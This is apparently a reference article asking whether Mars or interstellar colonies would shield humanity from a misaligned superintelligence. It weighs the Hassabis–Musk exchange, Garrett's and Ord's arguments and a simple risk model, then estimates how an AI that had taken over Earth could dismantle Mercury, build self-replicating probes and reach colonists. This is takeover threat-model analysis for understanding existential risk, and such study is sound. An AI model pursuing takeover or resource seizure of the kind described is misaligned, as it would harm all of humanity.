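# Could space colonies protect humanity from a misaligned superintelligence?

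## The idea of a second planet as insurance against AI

Some people propose that humans live permanently on more than one world, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. The idea is older than the modern worry about artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1950s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke warned that a humanity confined to Earth had too many eggs in one basket. The physicist Stephen Hawking later listed a supervirus, a nuclear war and a malevolent AI among the threats that could wipe out a one-planet species. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, gives the same reason for settling Mars.

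Of Hawking's examples, a virus could reach Mars only if somebody carried it there, but an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth might also be able to build a spacecraft. Whether a second planet would protect anyone from such an AI depends on how likely the AI is to follow people there, and those who have thought about this disagree sharply.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human survival. Even without malice, a system that used Earth's land, metal and sunlight for its own project could leave people with nothing to live on. A settlement, or colony, is a human community living permanently beyond Earth, and it is self-sufficient if it can survive without supplies from Earth. Space station crews are not self-sufficient because they depend on regular deliveries.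 An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### How distance protects people

An asteroid impact, supervolcano or pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would leave Mars untouched, so a self-sufficient colony there would survive. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute in Oxford, argues on these grounds that a threat to a single planet would no longer be existential. It adds that the colony could send relief after a disaster that only wrecked civilization on Earth. Mars also has some useful properties as a refuge. The months-long voyage would act as a quarantine, the signal delay would limit the flow of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons.

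The post's cautious estimate is that a second planet would at least halve the total risk. If disasters on the two planets are independent, the reduction is much larger. For example, if each planet has a 1 in 100 chance of being sterilized in a given century, the chance that both are sterilized in the same century is 1 in 10,000. A refuge also protects against dangers that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a vaccine or an asteroid-deflection program protects against only one danger.

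Critics reasonably reply that bunkers on Earth would protect people from some of the same threats for a small fraction of the price. Even after a nuclear war, Earth would still have air, water and soil, while Mars has no breathable air. The post was a response to a leader in *The Economist*, which called the fear of extinction "claptrap" because pandemics and wars, however terrible, leave survivors, whereas extinction "requires getting rid of everyone". A reader commenting under the post added that anyone able to kill the people in every bunker and submarine on Earth could easily kill those in a Mars colony too.

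Together, these replies make AI the hard case for the idea of a second planet as insurance. Some people on Earth would probably survive most of the disasters that a colony would certainly survive. A disaster that kills everyone, even in bunkers, is likely to involve something that seeks out survivors, and a misaligned superintelligence is the leading candidate. So the threat that gives people the strongest reason to want a second planet is also the one most likely to reach it. The Uehiro Centre's post concedes that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, and makes only the weaker claim that being spread out gives people more time to respond.

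### The exchange between Hassabis and Musk

The best-known version of the objection comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had lunch with Musk at SpaceX's California factory around 2012. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reported that Musk described a plan to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk, who had never considered that danger, was speechless, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

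Musk's biographer gives a different account. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk explained that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. This account doesn't mention machines traveling to Mars, so AI is one more reason to go, whereas in the account by Metz and colleagues it is the reason that going might not help. Hassabis's own recollection, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025), is consistent with both accounts. He recalled that Musk wanted Mars "as a backup planet, in case something went wrong here", and had probably not thought much about AI at that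 point.

Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind who has known Musk since their days at PayPal, gave a third account in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. As UnHerd (2025) reported it, Thiel said that Hassabis and Musk were arguing over whose project mattered more, AI or interplanetary travel, and that Musk went quiet when Hassabis told him, "Well, you know my AI will be able to follow you to ..." Thiel also claimed that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024.

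The evidence for that date is thin. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution* quotes the passage at more length. Over dinner in 2024, Thiel told Musk he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk answered that there was nowhere to go. About two hours later, Thiel concluded that Musk must have given up on Mars, so the change of mind is Thiel's inference from one remark about emigration. Thiel also thought Musk had given up on Mars only as a political project, a place to build a different society, and still believed in it as a technical one. According to Thiel, Musk feared that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." would come along. That is a worry about living under the wrong politics, and a colony with the wrong politics could still preserve the species.

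Other reports are also hard to reconcile with Musk losing faith in 2024. If Metz and colleagues are right, the objection that AI would follow people to Mars struck him in about 2012. Yet in March 2023 Musk speculated to Isaacson about the time left to build a lasting Mars colony before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilization on Earth, and said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". He would have had no reason to hurry if he believed the AI would follow. In May 2025, after the supposed loss of faith, Musk was still telling Fox News that colonizing Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilization, as UnHerd noted. These accounts could all be right if the remark took a decade to sink in and then only partly did. But the sources are also imprecise about dates in general. Isaacson places Musk's quarrel over AI with Google's Larry Page at a birthday party in 2013, while Metz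 and colleagues place what is plainly the same quarrel in 2015.

Musk has long warned that humans might be only the small starter program that boots up a digital successor. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now allowed that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for humanity, though he was still concerned about safety. In a December 2026 interview with the magazine *Tablet*, however, he called for backup archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Миронов's *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (2026) lists the dangers he had in mind as natural cataclysms, a global war and loss of control over AI. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the same interview, adds that Musk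 expects machine intelligence to outgrow biological intelligence by a factor of millions, ideally while watching over humans. An archive is a weaker hedge than a colony, because it can shorten a dark age only if people survive to read it.

Musk's state of mind is not evidence of whether an AI could follow people to Mars, but the exchange is useful because Hassabis stated the objection so briefly. Distance doesn't protect people from a threat that can follow them, and an AI might be able to.

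### What a colony could add

The strongest academic case for a second planet as insurance against AI comes from Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett proposes that telescopes have found no sign of other civilizations because AI tends to destroy technical civilizations within a century or two, before they have spread to several planets. This implies that spreading out in time would help, and Garrett gives several reasons why.

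One argument for a second planet is redundancy. If humans live on several well-separated worlds and AI goes wrong on one of them, people on the others may survive. How much this helps depends on the kind of disaster. In one scenario Garrett describes, rival powers build AI into their weapons and defense systems, decisions speed up beyond anyone's control, and the resulting nuclear war destroys both humans and machines. A colony would be excellent protection against that, because no AI would be left on Earth to pursue the colonists. In another, a superintelligence decides that biological creatures use too much energy and space, and removes them, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus. The virus would not spread beyond Earth, but the superintelligence would still be there, with a planet's resources and the same reasons to remove the colonists.

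Garrett argues that AI and humans have so far shared one limited physical space, and that the threat becomes less severe once they no longer do. Yet a page later, Garrett remarks that a "post-biological" civilization, one made of machines, would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread through the galaxy despite the long journeys. If that is right, separation from the AI is temporary unless something holds it back, a problem Garrett does not discuss.

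Garrett's next reason is that survivors on other worlds could see how the disaster happened and avoid repeating it. This is a real advantage over living on one planet, where nobody could study a completed AI takeover. But the colony would need to have watched the takeover closely enough to know what went wrong, and to survive long enough afterward to use the lesson. If colonists on Mars noticed only a sudden radio silence, they would learn to be afraid and not much else. The lesson is also useful only if the colony is going to build advanced AI of its own.

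The last reason, from Garrett, is that remote outposts could serve as test beds where people study advanced AI in isolation "without the immediate risk of global annihilation". In this case the colony takes the risk and Earth is the refuge. But a remote laboratory is safe for everyone else only if an AI that escapes control there cannot leave, and that is in dispute. If a hostile superintelligence could easily get from Earth to Mars, it could also easily get from Mars to Earth. Testing there might still give Earth some warning, and it would keep early, weaker systems away from Earth's networks and factories. But the strongest systems are the ones worth sending so far away, and isolating them helps only to the extent that they would find it hard to cross between planets.

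Garrett thinks superintelligence will probably arrive well before a lasting settlement on another planet does, so the hedge would not be available when people need it. His main recommendation is to regulate AI on Earth.

### Ord's objection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sorted existential risks by how correlated they are between planets. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are partly correlated, so a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another planet already has. Ord wrote that a few other risks are "almost completely correlated", meaning that if they strike one planet they will probably strike all. His examples were unaligned artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability or better whose goals do not match ours, and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space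 that would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Ord concluded that settling space could not by itself remove existential risk.

Ord's comparison of misaligned AI to vacuum collapse is a strong claim. A collapsing vacuum needs no fuel or motive, and nobody can defend against it. To reach a colony, an AI would have to build ships or find a way in by radio, consider the effort worthwhile, and overcome whatever the colonists do to stop it. The comparison holds only if each of those steps is close to certain for a superintelligence. Settlements could also fail together without anything travelling between them, if each built its own AI and made the same mistake.

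Garrett and Ord both think misaligned AI could end humanity, and neither expects colonies to be sufficient protection. They disagree only about how likely an AI that takes over one planet is to go on to wipe out the people on the others.

### What the hedge is worth

An illustrative model, created for this reference, makes that quantity explicit. Let the takeover chance, q, be the chance that AI built on Earth turns out misaligned and takes over the planet. Let the spread chance, s, be the chance that, if this happens, the takeover also ends every settlement elsewhere. Suppose there is one colony and it builds no dangerous AI of its own.

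With no colony, the chance of losing everyone is q. With the colony, two things must happen for everyone to die. Earth must fall, and then the colony must fall as a consequence. The chance of both is q × s. The value of the hedge is the difference:

q − q × s = q(1 − s)

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 10%. If such a catastrophe had a 95% chance of also destroying a space colony, the colony would lower the chance of total loss from 10% to 9.5%. If it had a 50% chance of destroying the colony, the chance of total loss would fall to 5%, a reduction ten times as large.

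| Spread chance (s) | Chance of losing Earth | Chance of losing everyone | Value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The colony removes a share 1 − s of the risk, regardless of q. A pessimist and an optimist about AI can therefore disagree about q and still agree on whether a colony cuts the danger by a twentieth or by half. How much that cut is worth does depend on q.

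A colony does nothing for the people on Earth, who die in every row of the table. For someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, a colony is worth almost nothing, since it saves a few thousand or perhaps a few million colonists. Its value lies in the generations who could come after them. The Uehiro Centre's post rests on the point that extinction is worse than any other disaster because it also prevents the lives of everyone who might have come later. A reader who rejects this argument has much less reason to care about s.

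If s is 95%, a colony is a poor substitute for making AI safer. Lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to 9.5% would reduce the chance of total loss by the same half point as the colony, and it would also protect billions of people on Earth. If s is 50%, the comparison is harder, because safety work would have to halve the chance of takeover to match the colony on the chance of total loss alone.

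The model treats q, the chance of an AI takeover, as fixed. If people on Earth took more risks with AI because they believed humanity had a backup, q would rise, which could reverse the result. When s, the chance that a takeover also destroys the colony, is 95%, an increase in q from 10% to a little over 10.5% cancels the entire benefit. With s at 50%, q would have to double. Relying on a weak hedge is therefore more dangerous than relying on a strong one. The model also assumes that the colony is self-sufficient when the takeover happens. A colony that still needs spare parts from Earth dies when the deliveries stop, so its s is 100% even if the AI never attacks it.

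To overcome a colony, the AI must be able to reach it, choose to do so, and defeat its defenses. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, s is about 51%. For s to reach 95%, each chance would have to be above 98%. These numbers are illustrative, and in one respect they make the colony look safer than it would be. The ability that gets an AI to Mars would also help it overcome the people there, so someone who grants the first step should usually treat the later ones as close to certain. A second route, such as a hostile signal, would raise s further. The remaining sections examine how large s is, beginning with whether an AI in control of Earth could build the industry it would need to launch anything.

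## How an AI could build the industry to launch probes

An AI that took over Earth would control the rockets and launch sites needed to reach Mars, where space agencies have landed machines since the 1970s. Colonies around other stars are harder to reach. A small fleet of fast starships could use more energy than the world now produces in a year, so the AI would probably have to build a larger industry than Earth has ever had.

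Most people who have worked on the problem propose roughly the same route. Robots on Earth learn to build and run factories without human help. A small "seed" factory then flies to the Moon, an asteroid or Mercury and builds more factories from local rock. Those factories make solar collectors until there are enough to form a Dyson swarm, which orbits the Sun and captures much of its light. The swarm powers launchers that send out probes, which can repeat the process wherever they land.

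### Why the factories must copy themselves

NASA engineers worked on the seed factory around 1980. Their study, which the National Space Society hosts as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a plant on the Moon that would eventually make space probes, planetary landers and more seed factories for other worlds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses an example from NASA's work to show why copying matters. Starting with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, a plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells.

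That is about 167 tons a year. As an illustration made for this reference, suppose the plant could also build copies of itself at that rate. It would finish the first copy in about seven months. If every plant kept copying, there would be 4,096 plants after 12 doublings, or about seven years. If they all then switched to making solar cells, they would finish the job in under nine years.

### Taking Mercury apart

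The best-known calculation of how far this could go comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that a probe could ever reach. For the energy they proposed a Dyson swarm, and for the material they chose Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. They made five assumptions:

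- The work starts with 1 square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- The collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, after beaming it back to Mercury.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space. The rest goes on breaking up and refining rock, or on waste.
- Processing material into collectors and moving them to the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

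On these assumptions the machines finish dismantling the planet in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

A rougher version of the calculation, made for this reference, shows why the industry could grow so quickly. At Mercury's distance, sunlight delivers about 9 kilowatts per square meter, so 1 square kilometer of collectors yields about 3 gigawatts, the output of three large nuclear reactors. A tenth of that power can launch 33 kilograms of rock off the planet every second, because each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity. In five years this adds up to about 5 million tons. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that spreading half of Mercury over a sphere the size of its orbit would give collectors a mass of 3.9 kilograms per square meter. At that density, half of the launched rock would make about 670 square kilometers of new collectors.

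One square kilometer of collectors becomes about 670 after one cycle, 450,000 after two and 300 million after three. Just under six cycles, or about 29 years, produce enough to surround the Sun. Each cycle moves hundreds of times as much rock as all the earlier ones combined, so almost all the mining happens at the end. This estimate is close to the published figure partly by luck, because it assumes that each cycle's collectors all arrive at once. If each kilogram instead has its own five-year delay, the total is closer to 35 years.

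The next table changes the inputs to the same rough model.

| Change to the assumptions | Years to surround the Sun |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Start with a hundredth of the panels | 33 |
| Each collector yields a tenth as many new ones | 45 |
| Each collector yields a hundredth as many new ones | 94 |
| A cycle takes 20 years | 97 |
| A cycle takes 1 year | 8 |

A hundredfold error in efficiency only triples the time. The length of the cycle matters more, and an industry run by a superintelligence may need less than five years per cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg also conclude that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop is possible.

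The table leaves out the limit set by heat. Armstrong and Sandberg mention only that cooling the planet's core could be a worry, but the problem looks much worse. If the machines did all the work on Mercury itself, and most of it in the last four years, each square meter of ground would have to shed more than 20 times as much heat as a square meter of the Sun's surface, and nothing solid would survive. To finish the job, the machines would have to do most of the refining in orbit, spread the work over many asteroids, or go much more slowly.

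The heat limit would do little to protect colonists because it comes so late. Through the first three cycles of the rough model, the extra heat is only about 18 watts per square meter. By then the collectors would produce about 45,000 times as much power as humanity uses today, so an AI that got no further would still have an enormous surplus for launching probes.

### The assumption that carries the rest

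Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation tracks energy but not machinery. If the power supply grows 670-fold in five years, the diggers, smelters and launchers have to keep pace, doubling every six or seven months with nobody there to fix them. Armstrong and Sandberg rely here on a more general premise from earlier in the paper, that people can automate any task that can be performed at all, including the construction of new machines and factories. This premise is the most doubtful part of the plan. If it is false, the growth loop never starts, whatever efficiencies the calculation assumes.

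They consider the weakest points to be the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets that slow the probes down. Both matter a great deal for crossing to another galaxy but little for reaching a colony on one of Saturn's moons.

Armstrong and Sandberg defend full automation by pointing out that nature already does it. Every bacterium builds copies of itself from raw materials, and people have generally been good at copying or co-opting nature. This is strong evidence that self-copying machines are possible, but weak evidence of how soon anybody could build them. They expected such machines within "the next few millennia", which is soon enough for their argument about colonizing other galaxies. But they don't say whether an AI could build them in 10 years or 500, a difference that would matter to colonists.

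### Launchers

Once the AI has enough power, launching the probes is comparatively simple. Rockets are poorly suited to very high speeds because they burn most of their fuel to accelerate the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose launching each probe with a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that accelerates a projectile, or pushing it with a laser. They assume that half the energy ends up in the probe. The probe carries only the fuel it needs to brake at its destination.

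In the most energy-intensive case with a 30-gram payload, sending about 1.5 billion probes, two to every galaxy within reach, takes six hours of the swarm's output, which gives the paper its title. With a 500-ton payload, the same launch takes 11,400 years. So the energy needed for a mass launch depends heavily on how small a self-copying machine can be.

### What a probe must contain, and how small it could be

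A self-replicating probe needs a recipe, a constructor and a copier. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), a physics paper on which transformations nature allows, describes how the constructor follows the recipe to build a new body from generic raw materials, and how the copier then gives that body its own copy of the recipe. A working probe also needs a power source, tools for mining and refining, a way to stop and land, and enough intelligence to cope with an asteroid that nobody has seen up close.

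The instructions weigh almost nothing, since about three grams of storage at the density of DNA could hold all the data humanity had when Armstrong and Sandberg were writing. The constructor, the machine that carries out the instructions, is the difficult part, and estimates of its mass vary widely.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one of the heavier designs. According to Freitas and Merkle, it was the first quantitative engineering study of a complete self-copying starship, and it left out nanotechnology. The part that does the copying weighs 500 tons and runs on nuclear fusion. Armstrong and Sandberg put its copying time at 500 years, mostly because fuel accumulates slowly, while an early draft by Freitas gives about 1,000 years per generation. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tons as an upper limit because Freitas assumed only modest improvements on the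 technology of the day.

Armstrong and Sandberg base their own figure of 30 grams on biology. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns, and the smallest weighs about a gram. Thirty grams leaves room for an AI and some manipulator arms. A molecular assembler lighter than a bacterium has been designed on paper, but Armstrong and Sandberg say there is no known way to engineer it. If *Tests of constructor theory* is right that a universal constructor, a machine able to build anything that can be built, has to be large enough to see, then an assembler that small could not be one, though a 30-gram machine would not be ruled out.

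The acorn is weaker evidence for a 30-gram replicator than it seems. It grows in soil with water, air and warmth, in an environment where its ancestors evolved. A probe that landed on an asteroid would find frozen rock in a vacuum, and it would have to make electronics. Nobody has a design for a replicator that small, so the 30-gram figure is best read as a guess at what very advanced technology might achieve.

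However, a probe's mass matters less when the targets are colonies near the Sun rather than a billion galaxies. An AI with thousands of times humanity's power supply could launch heavy probes at a few dozen targets.

### How far real machinery has come

The most detailed current plan is for the Moon and comes from *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025), a paper on how to look for traces of alien probes. The plan starts with a 10-ton seed factory that makes two copies of itself every six months. Each factory keeps working after it has been copied, so the number triples with each generation. After 13 generations, or six and a half years, there are about 1.5 million factories. Together they produce 90 million tons of goods a year, which Ellery notes is more than the United States' annual output of raw steel. Reactors burning lunar thorium would supply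 the power.

This growth rate is close to the one the Mercury calculation needs. But Ellery's six months is a design assumption, and no such factory exists. The Moon also lacks enough of some materials a factory needs, notably tungsten, nickel and cobalt, so Ellery's plan has to bring in metal from asteroids before the machines can copy themselves completely. Researchers are working on individual steps, and Ellery cites 2024 experiments on extracting alumina and aluminum from imitation lunar soil. Computer chips are the obvious obstacle, because chip plants are among the most complicated factories on Earth. An earlier paper from Ellery's university, *Self replicating probes in SETI*, describes a way to 3D-print simple neural circuits from similar materials, and calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent".

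Ivliev (2026) is more cautious in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June paper on why we haven't found aliens. Ivliev notes that no existing system can copy or repair itself in space without supplies from Earth, no AI has run an off-world facility alone for decades, and nobody can launch a probe to another star. Ivliev guesses that self-expanding space industry is 50 to 200 years away, but says this is only a rule of thumb.

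The 50-year guess is for a civilization in which AI and robotics keep improving. A superintelligence that already outperformed every human engineer would presumably need less time. But it would still have to wait for furnaces to heat up, prototypes to fail and cargo to reach Mercury, and nobody knows how much of the 50 years is such waiting.

It might also be able to use industry that humans had already built in space. Ivliev describes a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026. It is an orbiting data center, the first generation of a planned constellation of up to a million satellites. The longer-term vision includes factories on the Moon to make solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher to throw the finished satellites into deep space. The companies may not achieve these ambitions. If they do, an AI that took over Earth would find a small version of Armstrong and Sandberg's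 industry already running.

The AI would also have an advantage over a lone probe because it would still control Earth. Ivliev argues that complete self-copying is unnecessary if machines can make most of their parts, repair themselves and receive some spares. Suppose that factories in space could make 99% of their own mass and needed only chips and precision parts from Earth. Shipping a million tons a year would then support 100 million tons of new factories a year. Construction would be limited by shipments instead of growing exponentially, so the AI could not dismantle Mercury in 30 years this way, but it could still build plenty of probes.

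### Copying errors

Another objection is that self-copying machines would degrade over generations. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, takes this idea from the biology of aging. The part of a cell that makes proteins is itself partly made of proteins, so it makes its own replacements. If it makes too many errors, each generation is worse than the last until the process collapses. Kowald thinks self-copying probes, also called von Neumann probes, would have the same weakness.

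In Kowald's simple model, each probe works 95% as well as the one that built it, and copying stops when performance falls to 10% of the original. That happens after 45 generations, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. With stars five light-years apart and one hop per generation, the probes never get farther than 225 light-years from home. They also slow down along the way, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the second 100.

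Even if this is right, it would not protect anyone nearby. Nothing travels faster than light, so no human colony can be more than 225 light-years away for at least 225 years. Errors build up with each generation of probes, but an AI could use only a few generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes launch directly from home to distant targets and reach nearly every star in two or three generations. If each generation worked 5% less well than the last, third-generation probes would still work about 86% as well as the originals.

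Kowald's model poses a bigger problem for the industry at home. Growing from 1 square kilometer of collectors to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. If each doubling required a new generation of factories, the line of factories in the model would die out before the swarm was complete. An AI could avoid this by having each factory build 10 copies, which would reduce the number of generations to 16.

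The usual replies to Kowald involve error correction. Ellery suggests that the factories measure and recalibrate their tools in every generation, which would answer Kowald's objection. Human toolmakers have long produced tools more accurate than the ones they started with, so a copy need not be worse than its parent. Ellery also recommends the codes that computers use to detect and repair damaged data, but these protect the instructions, and Kowald's errors occur in the machinery, "without a single bit being changed" in the computer. Selection would also help, because real copies would vary, whereas in Kowald's model every copy is exactly 5% worse. A factory could test its products, scrap the bad ones and let only the best build more.

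Kowald accepts that a probe without this flaw is possible, as living cells show, but argues that nobody would bother to build one. Engineers who live for a few centuries, or even a few millennia, would want results within their lifetimes, so they would choose a probe that copies itself quickly and a little carelessly. Budget limits would also favor that choice. An AI has no fixed lifespan, and it might care a great deal about what happens in 50,000 years. It would still face trade-offs between speed and quality, but it would have far less reason to accept a line of probes that dies out.

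### Would anyone sensible build them?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that a wise civilization would foresee the danger of self-replicating probes and not build them. In their argument, which Wiley (2011) sets out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, a copying error might produce a probe that turned on its makers or ignored the limits on its numbers, and its descendants could then convert the whole galaxy into more probes. Ellery quotes Sagan and Newman's figure of about 10^47 probes after 150 generations.

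The physicist Frank Tipler, whose work they were answering, had already replied that engineers could design the probes so that any copy with an error would never work. A checksum, a number that changes if any part of the probe's building instructions changes, might be enough. Wiley compares copying errors in probes to the mutations that cause cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take roughly 100 billion copyings, about one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

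The objection has little force against a misaligned AI, whoever is right about mutant probes. Sagan and Newman argued that wise beings would hold back for fear of destroying themselves by accident, and their argument required nearly every civilization to do so. Wiley lists three ways a runaway probe might arise, but sets aside the one with a malevolent maker because neither side had it in mind. That case is close to the one that matters for colonists, because a misaligned AI's probes would be dangerous to them even if they worked exactly as intended.

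Part of the argument survives, because an AI might fear that its distant copies would drift away from its goals and become rivals. Ivliev expects a strategic AI to treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk. It could limit the number of generations, as Ellery suggests by analogy with the limit on how often human cells can divide, or it could send probes that do not copy themselves. Neither precaution would help the colonists much, because Ivliev estimates that there are only about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, and an AI with even a small part of a Dyson swarm could build a probe for each of them at home.

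## How fast the probes could travel

The time a colony would have depends on how fast the AI's probes could fly, and today's spacecraft are slow. NASA's Perseverance rover took 203 days to reach Mars in 2020 and 2021. New Horizons, launched in January 2006, took nine and a half years to reach Pluto. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 km per second. In *Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Bailer-Jones (2026) calculates that at this speed it would need 77,000 years to cover the 4.25 light-years to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Getting there in 50 years would require 8.5% of the speed of light, about 1,500 times Voyager 1's speed.

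Known physics allows that speed and much higher ones. The obstacles are the energy needed to accelerate, the fuel needed to stop, collisions with dust, and heating by the thin gas between the stars. These matter a great deal for a probe traveling to another star but very little for one traveling to Mars or Saturn.

### Getting up to speed

The rocket equation shows why rockets are poorly suited to very high speeds. The speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Logarithms grow slowly, so adding more fuel soon adds little speed. The exhaust from the best chemical fuel, hydrogen burned with oxygen, leaves the engine at about 4.5 km per second. A rocket that is 95% fuel then gains 13.5 km per second, and one that is 99% fuel gains only 21 km per second. To reach 0.01c, or 3,000 km per second, a chemical rocket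 would have to start out far heavier than the observable universe.

Close to the speed of light the equation needs a correction. Armstrong and Sandberg use this version:

v = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here v is the change in speed, u the exhaust speed, m₀ the starting mass and m₁ the final mass. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so no amount of fuel takes the rocket past c. Rearranged to give the mass, the equation becomes:

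m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

A rocket's launch mass grows exponentially with the ratio of its target speed to its exhaust speed. Engineers can reduce this mass by using a faster exhaust or by not carrying the launch fuel on board.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes with coilguns and lasers, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for speeding up. This greatly reduces their launch mass because, as Bailer-Jones (2026) explains in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, a rocket that has to speed up and then stop needs the square of the mass ratio required to do only one of these. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission-powered probe, which uses its rocket only to stop from 0.5c, weighs about 31 tons at launch. If it also had to reach 0.5c under its own power, it would weigh 32 million tons.

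A coilgun that accelerated the probe at 40,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 35 million km long, nearly a quarter of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Lasers and particle beams need no barrel.

Launching one probe at 0.5c would also take about a year and a half of humanity's present energy consumption, assuming half the energy is wasted. After only three cycles of growth, the unfinished Dyson swarm described earlier could supply an AI with that much energy in 18 minutes.

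Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out the most that energy could ever allow. Imagine a civilization with a fixed stock of matter. It makes a share f of the stock into probes and converts all the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The highest speed the probes can reach is:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

If half the mass becomes probes and the rest becomes energy to launch them, the probes reach 0.87c. If 99% becomes probes, they still reach 0.14c. No known technology can turn bulk matter entirely into energy, so real launches would fall short of these speeds. But this limit only matters for someone sending a vast mass of probes. An AI pursuing a few dozen colonies would need so few probes that they would use almost none of the mass, and something other than energy would limit their speed.

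### Stopping at the other end

A probe must stop before it can mine an asteroid and copy itself, and a launcher light-years away cannot help it slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how heavy a probe must be at launch for its rocket to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest.

| Speed before braking | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tons |
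| 0.8c | 208 grams | 13.6 tons | 32 million tons |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tons | More than Jupiter |

The paper covers one case for each fuel, with a probe slowing down from 0.5c using fission, 0.8c using fusion and 0.99c using antimatter. The mass needed in each case depends heavily on the assumed exhaust speed (about 0.04c for fission, 0.08c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter).

Small changes in exhaust speed make a huge difference because a probe's mass depends on it exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket can extract 90% of the energy in its uranium, and concede that this may be their least conservative assumption. At 50%, the 31-ton probe would weigh about 3,500 tons. The masses could also be overestimates. Sandberg's *Space races* uses 0.119c for fusion exhaust, which would cut the 13.6-ton probe to about 300 kg.

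The most detailed fusion design, Project Daedalus, is less promising. This 1970s British Interplanetary Society study described a 50,000-ton rocket that would ignite 250 small fuel pellets a second for four years. It would reach 0.123c with a 450-ton payload and have no fuel left for braking. Bailer-Jones gives its exhaust speed as 0.033c. At that exhaust speed, bringing one kilogram to rest from 0.1c takes a probe of about 21 kg at launch, from 0.2c about 470 kg, and from 0.8c hundreds of billions of tons. So with the kind of engine that people have designed, the launch mass needed for rocket braking becomes very large somewhere between 0.1c and 0.2c.

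A probe could also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire that carries a current. The loop's magnetic field pushes against the charged particles between the stars. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated this braking in the very thin gas near the Sun and, in one comparable case, found it about four times less effective than an earlier study had. To stop at Proxima Centauri from a tenth of the speed of light, a craft would need a loop 1,600 km in radius and a total mass of about 1,500 tons. A total mass of 400 tons would be enough if the trip took 100 years instead of 58.

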